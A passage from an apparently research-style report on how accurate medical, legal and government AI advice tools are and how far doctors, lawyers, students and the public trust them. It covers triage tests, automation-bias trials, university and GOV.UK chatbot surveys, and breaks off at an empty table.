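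Clinicians also disagree about the right answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases whose urgency ChatGPT Health underrated. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed the emergency department. If that physician is right, most of the headline failures were defensible advice. But the physician checked only a small sample of answers, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues say this check does not establish that any model's advice is safe.

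A later test suggests that the choice of general assistant also matters. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These questions differ from those put to ChatGPT Health, so the lower rates are not evidence of progress.

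### Where a narrow tool gains or loses accuracy

Retrieval helps most when the answer has changed or is too obscure for the model to produce without looking it up. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI a question that assumed an outdated time limit for a type of lawsuit. Congress had amended the law, and the tool pointed out the mistake and cited the current section. A model without retrieval might have missed the change.

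Each step between question and answer can also introduce an error, and the legal tools provide examples of most of them:

1. The search can return the wrong document. Software that looks for similar wording probably matched "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten" to a case with a plaintiff named William Luther and many mentions of a judge. In law, similar wording is a poor guide anyway, because a passage may come from another state or from a decision that a higher court has overruled.
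2. The model can misread the right document. The Westlaw tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States*, and elsewhere it presented one side's argument as the court's ruling.
3. The model can favour what it learned in training. If a rule has an exception, it may have read far more text about the rule and apply that even with the exception in front of it.
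4. The citations can hide the problem. The Westlaw tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software blocks citations to such cases but not the statements drawn from them, which removes the reader's best chance of noticing.

A specialist publisher's obvious advantage is good sources, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, with a win difference of 38.8 points. The general models in that comparison could search the web, so retrieval alone can't explain the lead. But a small collection can also leave a tool unable to answer fully. Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of the questions without a complete answer because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. An open refusal is easier for a user to deal with than a false answer, even if the user may find it useless.

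Extra training on medical or legal text has a mixed record. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Microsoft researchers, showed that GPT-4, with better prompts and no extra medical training, made 27% fewer errors on US medical exam questions than the best specialist models, which included Google's Med-PaLM 2. A more recent test, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, found that medical models other than MedGemma-27B did no better than several general ones. One possible cause is that the medical training weakened their general reasoning. But many of the medical models were also smaller or older, so the test can't separate the effect of the training from that of the underlying model.

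The fairest comparison is between a model and the same model with extra training. Google's MedGemma is a medical version of its general model Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did only slightly worse on general tests than Gemma models of the same size, and that it beat much larger general models on medical images. So extra training need not do much damage to a model's general ability, and a small specialist model can be a good choice where cost matters.

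A narrow tool's lead over general models may also not last. In *GastroGPT*, experts gave the gastroenterology chatbot of the same name an average of 8.1 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. The test used only ten cases, and newer models have replaced all three competitors. Those scores are no reason to prefer GastroGPT today unless its developer has also moved it to a newer model.

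Instructions alone can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon the patient needed care. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable advice in 90.0% of the 60 triage cases, compared with 74.2% to 86.7% in the four other formats. They ran this format only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

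Safety rules can improve one aspect of a tool and harm another. *MATRI* (2026) describes an assistant for maternal health that answers urgent questions with fixed replies instead of the model's own. On 781 real questions, this reduced unnecessary medical information and made the assistant more likely to admit that it didn't know. But the fixed replies were in English, so some of the women with the most urgent questions got an answer in English when they had written in another language.

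### One name, several models

Models that share a maker and a name can fail in different ways. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%. Both responded to the rest with some form of "I don't know." If each model lacked the answer to 40 out of 100 questions, Carbon would give about four wrong answers and Argon fewer than two.

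The guessing rate is not an error rate. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%, and Argon could still give more wrong answers than Carbon if it lacked nearly three times as many of the facts. The difference in guessing rates still matters a good deal for a narrow tool, because users who can't check an answer depend on the model not to guess. They could not tell from a "powered by Gemini 4" line whether they had Argon or Carbon.

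Users often can't find out which version of a narrow tool they are using. The OpenEvidence system that Feng and colleagues tested had no version number, so they could identify it only by its date, 15 June 2026.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT from four countries in the Global South and found no improvement in safety as OpenAI upgraded the models. In every country, more than half of the users had received at least one high-risk answer. Newer models could still do better on the same question, since people may bring harder questions to a model that seems more capable.

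### What test scores leave out

Scores on tests of medical knowledge do little to predict whether a model can apply it. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians wrote 1,536 items in Chinese and linked each medical claim in the scoring criteria to a source. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on guideline knowledge, but between 0.182 and 0.447 on realistic cases with laboratory results. They usually picked out the relevant facts about the patient (average score 0.770), but rarely matched those facts to the right evidence (0.165) or made the right recommendation (0.160).

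A user who tests a clinical assistant on guidelines could therefore see it answer almost perfectly and then trust it far too much with a real patient. The models' ranking also changed between levels, so the best model on guidelines isn't necessarily the best one for a clinic.

Most tests also consist of a single message and a single reply. Feng and colleagues excluded questions that doctors had asked mid-conversation. *CARE-Bench* (2026) points out that such a test can't show whether a system changes its advice when the patient reveals something new. This is a serious gap for triage. In the patient-style prose test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the answers made the decision to seek urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question.

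It is unclear whether real conversations would make the tools look better or worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse, because people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice, whereas the written cases were complete and precise. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask about what a patient leaves out. They propose a test in which researchers script the patient's replies, so that a model can ask questions before its advice is scored.

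## Trials of clinicians and lawyers working with AI advice

Clinicians and lawyers can compare a tool's answer with what they already know, which most of the public can't do with a medical or legal chatbot. If expertise protects people from overtrusting a tool, wrong advice should rarely mislead these professionals. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in the advice, and by giving a working tool to some professionals but not to others.

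### Wrong advice before chatbots

Older systems misled trained users quite easily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't include unaided reading, so part of each gap may be because the correct suggestions helped.

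Machines that interpret heart tracings have had a similar effect. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

A tool that sometimes misleads its users can still help them on average. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study from 2021, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by 13.2 percentage points on everyday cases. Wrong advice, given on other cases, lowered it by 24 points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. If both effects stayed the same whatever the tool's error rate, the advice would improve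 diagnoses on average as long as it was wrong less than about 35% of the time (13.2 / (13.2 + 24) ≈ 0.35).

### Doctors trained to question ChatGPT

General assistants can mislead doctors too, even those trained to evaluate AI answers critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians got GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

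Doctors given the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points for reasoning and 18.3 points for the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

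According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed advice may have hurt the performance of doctors who read it more than the group results indicate.

The trial does not show that the course was useless, because every doctor took it. It also does not show that the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone, because the comparison group had ChatGPT's help too. The planted errors made the advice wrong half the time. A doctor who had found ChatGPT right in nine cases out of ten would reasonably have expected better advice, and would have done badly in this trial by relying on it.

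### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors often learn how their patients fare, which could correct misplaced trust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people who said they worked as physicians. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

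The drug helped in one experiment and had no effect in the other. Afterwards, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that works (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
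| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. But in the experiment with the working drug, each physician had little evidence to learn from. At the average treatment rates, a physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many recover on their own. The physician also treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. With numbers that small, the two recovery rates will differ by more than 14 points about one time in three by chance. A physician who started out believing the AI therefore had no compelling reason to stop. The average difference of 18.5 points in the ratings still came from the labels, because chance differences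 should largely cancel out over 105 physicians.

The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the experiment with the useless drug. A typical physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as with the drug. Yet physicians gave the drug an average rating of 47.2 for this group, when the correct rating was 0. The AI's labels explain the further 20 points they gave it for the "highly sensitive" group, but not the whole mistake, since people often credit a useless treatment when most patients would get better anyway.

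It is also unclear how much the physicians' responses depended on the labels coming from an AI. Neither experiment had a group that saw labels from a human expert, and Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they showed laypeople labels without explicitly attributing them to an AI. They point out that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody had told the participants whether this classification had passed any tests, and many probably assumed it had.

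### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Other doctors have trusted an AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) report an online experiment with 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association. For each of 24 images, the dermatologists rated a skin lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

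The dermatologists were right in 63.9% of cases on their own and 64.9% with the AI. If they had adopted every AI verdict, they would have been right in 79%. On Schemmer's two measures, they switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Out of 5,352 answers, the advice led them to correct 139 wrong ones and abandon 82 right ones.

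The scoring may exaggerate the dermatologists' stubbornness. Any answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after a correct warning got no credit. The researchers also chose the AI's errors at random, regardless of difficulty. A dermatologist who saw the AI call an obviously harmless mole malignant may have discounted its other advice, as people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments judged an AI harshly for failing at easy tasks.

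Timing could explain part of the difference between the dermatologists and the physicians who followed the worthless labels. The dermatologists answered before they saw the AI's answer, while those physicians saw the label before they decided. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to a language model when its recommendation came first. But the general practitioners in the 2021 pilot also answered first, and they still did 24 points worse when given wrong advice about skin lesions. They presumably knew less about skin disease and so were less able to defend their first answer.

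In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases to diagnose with or without GPT-4, a general assistant. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though the model performed well on its own, according to a review of such trials in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

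### An AI second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, found that clinicians also ignored good advice from a narrow tool at work. The tool, AI Consult, is GPT-4o with instructions, examples and a summary of clinical guidelines, but no extra training. It reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, then shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can still keep the original decision.

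Penda had tried a version that gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. In early 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from this trial. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work there.

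At first the red alerts changed little. Clinicians who could see them left at least one unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues whose software ran without showing alerts. Penda made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits, and managers told clinicians how they ranked in acting on red alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

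The benefit grew over the same period. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In the following seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors.

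The alerts were worth considering but not following automatically. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the software's final treatment rating was red, and in 33.6% of those where it was green. A clinician who checked no further after a green rating would therefore have missed many problems, which is the error of omission that Skitka described in the cockpit. Clinicians with the tool still made fewer errors overall, so the benefit of the alerts outweighed any carelessness that green ratings caused.

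In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,347 patients of 103 Penda clinicians for 14 days to test whether the tool improved patient outcomes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool still ran on GPT-4o. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

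In the same trial, experts examined 1,000 of the red alerts and considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases and found fault with the other 716. Clinicians had rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the cases the experts faulted. Since the advice was usually sound, the experts probably objected most often to what the clinician had left out.

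A tool can reduce the errors reviewers find in patient records without a clear gain for patients. Only about one patient in fifty had a treatment failure, so even a useful tool could prevent few of them. But reviewers in both studies judged care from the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more can improve the record more than the care.

Another trial checked whether doctors had copied a narrow tool's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a referral chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but the result doesn't show whether the doctors weighed the chatbot's assessments carefully or ignored them.

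### Law students with a legal product and a general model

The medical trials each tested a single source of advice, but Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, let the same people use both a narrow tool and a general model. The narrow tool was Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves legal sources and writes much of the prompt for the user. The general model was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The study used versions of both that are no longer current.

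The 127 participants were law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. After some training with the models, they completed six assignments, two with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports gains of about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. The general model, o1-preview, also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments.

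The students' work contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent, about as many as when they used no AI. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinations and each hallucination occurred independently, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Vincent therefore probably leads to fewer hallucinations than o1-preview, but the difference could be due to chance.

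These counts can't show which tool the students relied on too much, because they include only the false statements that survived into the submitted work. Suppose o1-preview had given the students 44 false statements and Vincent 12. The students would have missed a quarter of the errors from each tool, and the entire difference in the counts would be due to the tools. If each tool had instead given them 22, the students would have missed half of o1-preview's errors and only 14% of Vincent's. That could happen because Vincent links its answers to legal sources, which makes them easier to check. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to record what each tool showed the students and compare it with what the students handed in.

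The results suggest that a well-calibrated student would have trusted o1-preview's analysis more than its citations and turned to Vincent when citations mattered most. Lee and See would call this high functional specificity.

### Where the trust came from

These trials show what professionals did with AI advice, but they mostly did not relate it to earlier trust in a general assistant. A doctor in Pakistan who accepted a flawed diagnosis from ChatGPT may have trusted it after months of good answers, assumed that researchers would not hand out bad advice, or had no particular trust in it but been short of time, with about 12 minutes for each case. Each of these would have lowered the scores in the same way.

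Two of the studies measured something users brought with them. In one, the experiment with the working drug, physicians completed a questionnaire about their attitude to AI in general. Those with a more positive attitude tended to rate the fictitious classifier as more reliable (a correlation of 0.37), but attitude did not significantly predict how they treated patients. The physicians completed the questionnaire after the task, so their experience with the classifier may have affected their attitude to AI, rather than the reverse. With only 105 physicians, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on treatment.

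Küper and colleagues asked the dermatologists how far they agreed with statements such as "Technology is reliable." Those who agreed more tended to trust the AI more and to move further towards its answers. Each additional point on the five-point agreement scale was associated, through trust, with moving about 2.4 percentage points more of the distance from their own answer to the AI's. This is a noticeable effect given that the average dermatologist moved only about 10% of the distance.

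Dermatologists who were generally more ready to trust technology were no better at telling good advice from bad. Each additional point on the scale of this readiness was associated, through trust, with about 2.5 points more switching to right advice and 3 points less resistance to wrong advice. This readiness seems to have influenced how much advice they took, but not how well they chose it. The scale does not measure whether trust carries over from one assistant to another, because a person can think technology reliable and ChatGPT unreliable.

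The Kenyan results suggest that an institution can lead clinicians to rely on a tool. The base model stayed the same throughout, but clinicians left about half as many visits with an unresolved red alert once colleagues vouched for the tool and managers began to track its use. Some of that drop must be due to the faster software and better-chosen alerts. The drop also does not necessarily mean that the clinicians trusted AI Consult more, because someone whose manager counts unresolved alerts has a reason to resolve them, whatever they think of the advice.

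### Does expertise help?

In the mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, and slightly more often when it was right. They were therefore better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more sceptical. Even so, they misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

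The more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less but were not much better at judging its advice. Their lower trust made them slightly better at resisting wrong advice and slightly worse at accepting right advice. The AI raised accuracy by 0.7 points for those with up to five years in the field and by 1.1 points for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Expertise may also make professionals' mistakes less serious. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists working with an AI missed a carcinoma in 35 reviews, and in 19 of these the AI had missed it too. Specialists in head and neck disease made less serious mistakes on these slides. One of them rejected the AI's finding of a mild abnormality and chose a severe one, which was still wrong but closer to the truth. The shared errors came from only six cases, and the pathologists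 had found the cancer without help in just five of these reviews. The slides in the other reviews may have been hard to read, so they are weak evidence that the AI misled anyone.

In law, AI advice may help less skilled people most. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 improved law students' analysis only slightly and inconsistently, and that where it did help, the weakest students improved most. Those students are probably also the least able to notice its mistakes.

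### Does feedback help?

Whether feedback corrects trust seems to depend on how clearly it identifies an error. The physicians with the imaginary patients saw every outcome immediately, which most doctors can't expect, and still followed the AI's labels. But one patient's recovery is almost no evidence of whether a classification is right. To find the AI's error, the physicians had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients, preferably after withholding the drug from some whom the AI had recommended for it, so those who followed the labels closely saw the least evidence that could have proved the labels wrong.

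Clinicians at Penda got a different kind of feedback, on their own work. Over the study, the share of visits in which their first entries set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who saw no alerts. Those who saw alerts had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least to write records that set off fewer alerts, but neither would help them recognise a wrong alert.

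An invented court case is much easier to identify as an error, because a lawyer who looks it up will not find it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had met none. The paper interprets checking as a reaction to these encounters. It is equally possible that students who check more find more fabrications, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

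Lawyers can't easily replace this experience with published test results. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that each study covers particular tools on particular tasks, so even several studies together don't show how a given tool will perform on a lawyer's current matter. Lawyers have to keep checking the answers, which is hard to sustain when most turn out to be right. LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI* reports that researchers at the University of Wollongong saw users' early caution give way to misplaced trust in polished answers, which the researchers call "verification drift".

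## Surveys, public pilots and court cases from tools in use

Few of the trials with doctors and lawyers recorded what participants already thought of general assistants. A survey at a German university comes closer to doing so, because it asked the same people about the university's own chatbot and about ChatGPT when both ran on GPT-4o. Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and staff between March and May 2025, a few months after the university launched its chatbot. Of these, 116 used both systems at least once a month, 70 used only the university's chatbot and 217 used only ChatGPT.

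### The same model under a university's name

The university had changed little besides the interface. It had not trained the model further, and its standing instruction was just "You're a helpful assistant." It had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Unlike ChatGPT, the university's tool could not search the web or read uploaded files. But it protected privacy better, because it kept chats out of model training and processed data within the EU.

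The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Used both: university tool | Used both: ChatGPT | Used only university tool | Used only ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | 2.47 | 3.17 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 4.29 | 4.10 |

People who used both systems trusted the university's tool more and reported fewer hallucinations from it. They said they were about equally careful with both, for example in checking important facts elsewhere. But the three questions about caution could easily have missed a difference, because people's answers to them were only weakly correlated.

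The higher trust may not mean that people expected better answers. Only one of the four trust questions was about the system's ability, and the others covered general trust, good intentions and integrity. People also rated the two systems almost equally useful (4.01 for the university's tool and 3.98 for ChatGPT).

People saw the largest difference between the systems in privacy, and those with fewer privacy concerns about a system tended to trust it more. If that relationship also holds when one person compares two systems, the difference in privacy concerns would account for about 0.4 points of the 0.52-point difference in trust. Much of the extra trust may therefore be a reasonable response to better data protection.

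The people who used only one system don't fit this explanation well. They also differed on privacy, yet their trust ratings were nearly the same, and there were enough of them to rule out a difference as large as 0.52. Direct comparison may bring out the difference, since someone who rates two systems one after the other is more likely to notice how they differ. Alternatively, people who are unhappy with ChatGPT may be more likely to take up a second tool, which would fit the finding that those who used both trusted ChatGPT less than those who used only ChatGPT.

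The survey's design may also have favoured the university's tool. Hannig and colleagues recruited partly through that tool's start page, which would mostly reach people who like it, and they always asked about the tool before asking about ChatGPT.

### Did users misjudge its accuracy?

Hannig and colleagues gave both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, to compare users' impressions with the systems' performance. The university's tool gave false answers to 25 questions and ChatGPT to 19. The researchers consider users' impressions miscalibrated, because users had noticed fewer hallucinations in the university's tool, which may produce more of them. They suggest that the university's branding and the lack of a warning in the chat window made users less attentive.

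The test is too small to support this. If the two systems were equally accurate and made their errors independently, a gap of at least six questions would occur about 27% of the time. Both systems answered the same questions, so a stricter test would count only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the university's tool had missed all 19 questions that ChatGPT missed, plus six more, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If ChatGPT had missed just one question that the university's tool got right, the figure would be about 7%. The published totals don't show which questions each system missed.

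In a second test, HaluEval, the systems had to recognise hallucinations in 10,000 examples. The university's tool did slightly better, getting 71.9% right compared with ChatGPT's 70.1%. With that many examples, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but recognising a false answer is a different skill from not producing one.

The two systems shared a model, so they were probably about equally accurate on questions that did not need a web search. Users still saw a difference between them, which may come from how they used each one. They used ChatGPT more often, and 67% used it to search for information, compared with 53% for the university's tool. A chatbot has more opportunities to produce fabricated information when users search for facts than when they ask it to polish a paragraph.

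The survey asked whether people had noticed a system making up facts. Many had probably known ChatGPT for longer, including when it ran on weaker models. The difference remained after Hannig and colleagues adjusted for how often people used each system, but that adjustment doesn't account for how long they had used it.

An experiment could separate these explanations from the effect of branding. Researchers would show people the same answers, some of them false, under either the university's logo or ChatGPT's, and count how many false answers people caught. If the university's logo makes people less attentive, they should catch fewer false answers under it.

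### Experience or the institution?

In a survey by Hannig and colleagues, each additional point of trust in the university was associated with 0.34 points more trust in its chatbot and 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT, which the university had nothing to do with. The most likely reason is that some people are more trusting in general. The researchers had expected a larger gap between trust in the two chatbots among people who thought best of the university, but they did not find one.

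The institution could still have a modest effect. The difference between those two figures is 0.07, and the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.10 and 0.23. The study also had far fewer than the 250 dual users planned.

The survey also gives a little evidence on carry-over. Its published averages and test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.54 between people's trust in ChatGPT and their trust in the university's tool. Carry-over from ChatGPT to the newer tool would produce such a correlation, but so would a general tendency to trust, as in the Biswas experiment. Either way, a user's trust in ChatGPT would have predicted their trust in the university's tool fairly well.

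Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* and found a similar link between trust in ChatGPT and trust in language models as a whole (a correlation of 0.59). Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the others did (3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85). This may be because use builds trust or because people who trust ChatGPT use it more. In the German survey, people used ChatGPT more often than the university's tool but trusted it less, so frequent use doesn't always go with higher trust.

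Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT somewhat less than other students did (3.06 compared with 3.35). ChatGPT's reputation did not significantly predict trust once the researchers controlled for other qualities, such as its perceived expertise. A famous name in a "powered by" line may therefore do little to raise trust among people who already have their own experience with the product.

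The Edinburgh students' trust also depended on the task. They trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and producing citations was among the tasks they trusted it least for. One student reported trusting it for research until several references turned out not to exist. This kind of functional specificity, which the student acquired by looking things up, would help the user of a legal assistant.

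In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, the students who had the most faith in ChatGPT's references also tended to trust it most overall. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as automation bias, but it is weak evidence of that because the survey measured only students' beliefs, and automation bias concerns how people act on an answer.

### GOV.UK Chat and the crown logo

A trial of a UK government chatbot gave more direct evidence that an institution's name can lead people to expect too much. The Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to try a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 to answer questions from the pages of GOV.UK, the government's website. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care.

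The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, while others thought they would notice any error. Some thought the answers could not be wrong at all, because the information came from GOV.UK. They were confusing the reliability of the documents with that of the chatbot, which can misstate what a correct page says, just as the legal research tools misstated real court decisions. Users also took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy.

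The pilots are good evidence that the brand misleads some users, but they can't show how much it raises trust on average. The Government Digital Service did not publish how many people held each belief, and nobody tested the same chatbot under a different name.

In response, the designers added short messages that users see before their first question, including an explanation of hallucinations. In later research, just under 80% of participants understood that the chatbot could be wrong. The share was much lower in earlier tests, but the researchers worded the question differently in those, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

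The messages present errors as a limitation of all generative AI, so that users don't think they are specific to GOV.UK Chat. This is accurate, but it also encourages people to judge the tool by their experience with other chatbots, which would be a mistake if its accuracy is different.

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the tool's accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and that it scored higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but does not give the other assistants' scores. An answer that covered only part of the question could count as inaccurate. The latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so a general assistant on a related model may be worse at answering these questions.

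GOV.UK Chat is now 90% accurate. A user who believes that official answers are never wrong expects 100% and overestimates it by 10 points, compared with 24 points at the time of the earliest test. A user whose general assistant is often wrong about benefits and tax may expect 75% and underestimate it by 15 points. A survey that averaged their expectations would get 87.5%, which would make them look well calibrated even though each is wrong by at least 10 points.

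The second kind of user may become more common. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites figures from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, suggesting that 54% of adults use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. It also announced the chatbot's official launch in May 2026, only in the GOV.UK phone app, with a website version to follow.

Between the chatbot's quiet release on 26 March and its launch weeks later, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. In the preceding pilot, it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. At the same rates, and if all 15,000 questions were in scope, about 1,300 answers would have been wrong or incomplete.

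Even if the chatbot scores higher on this test, its answers can still have gaps that users may not see. Tax Adviser, a magazine for tax professionals, points out that the chatbot draws on GOV.UK's general guidance but not on the tax authority's more detailed manuals. An answer can therefore repeat the guidance correctly and still miss a rule that applies to the person asking. Someone who follows the link to check the answer will find that it agrees with the page, and may not check further.

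The Open Data Institute found that general assistants were generally accurate on questions about UK public services, but did not reliably put official information first or indicate when they couldn't answer. Some gave very long answers, and their accuracy fell when the researchers made them answer more briefly. A government tool that shortens answers for the public has to avoid the same loss of accuracy.

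### Better answers, worse ratings

In Canada, users' ratings of one AI tool fell as it improved, which suggests that they could not judge its accuracy for themselves. Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) describes three trials of the tool, AI Answers, which uses GPT-4.1 to answer questions from Canadian government websites. Experts judged a sample of the answers, with help from automatic scoring in the last trial, and users could say whether an answer had been helpful.

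| Trial | Questions asked | Accurate answers | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
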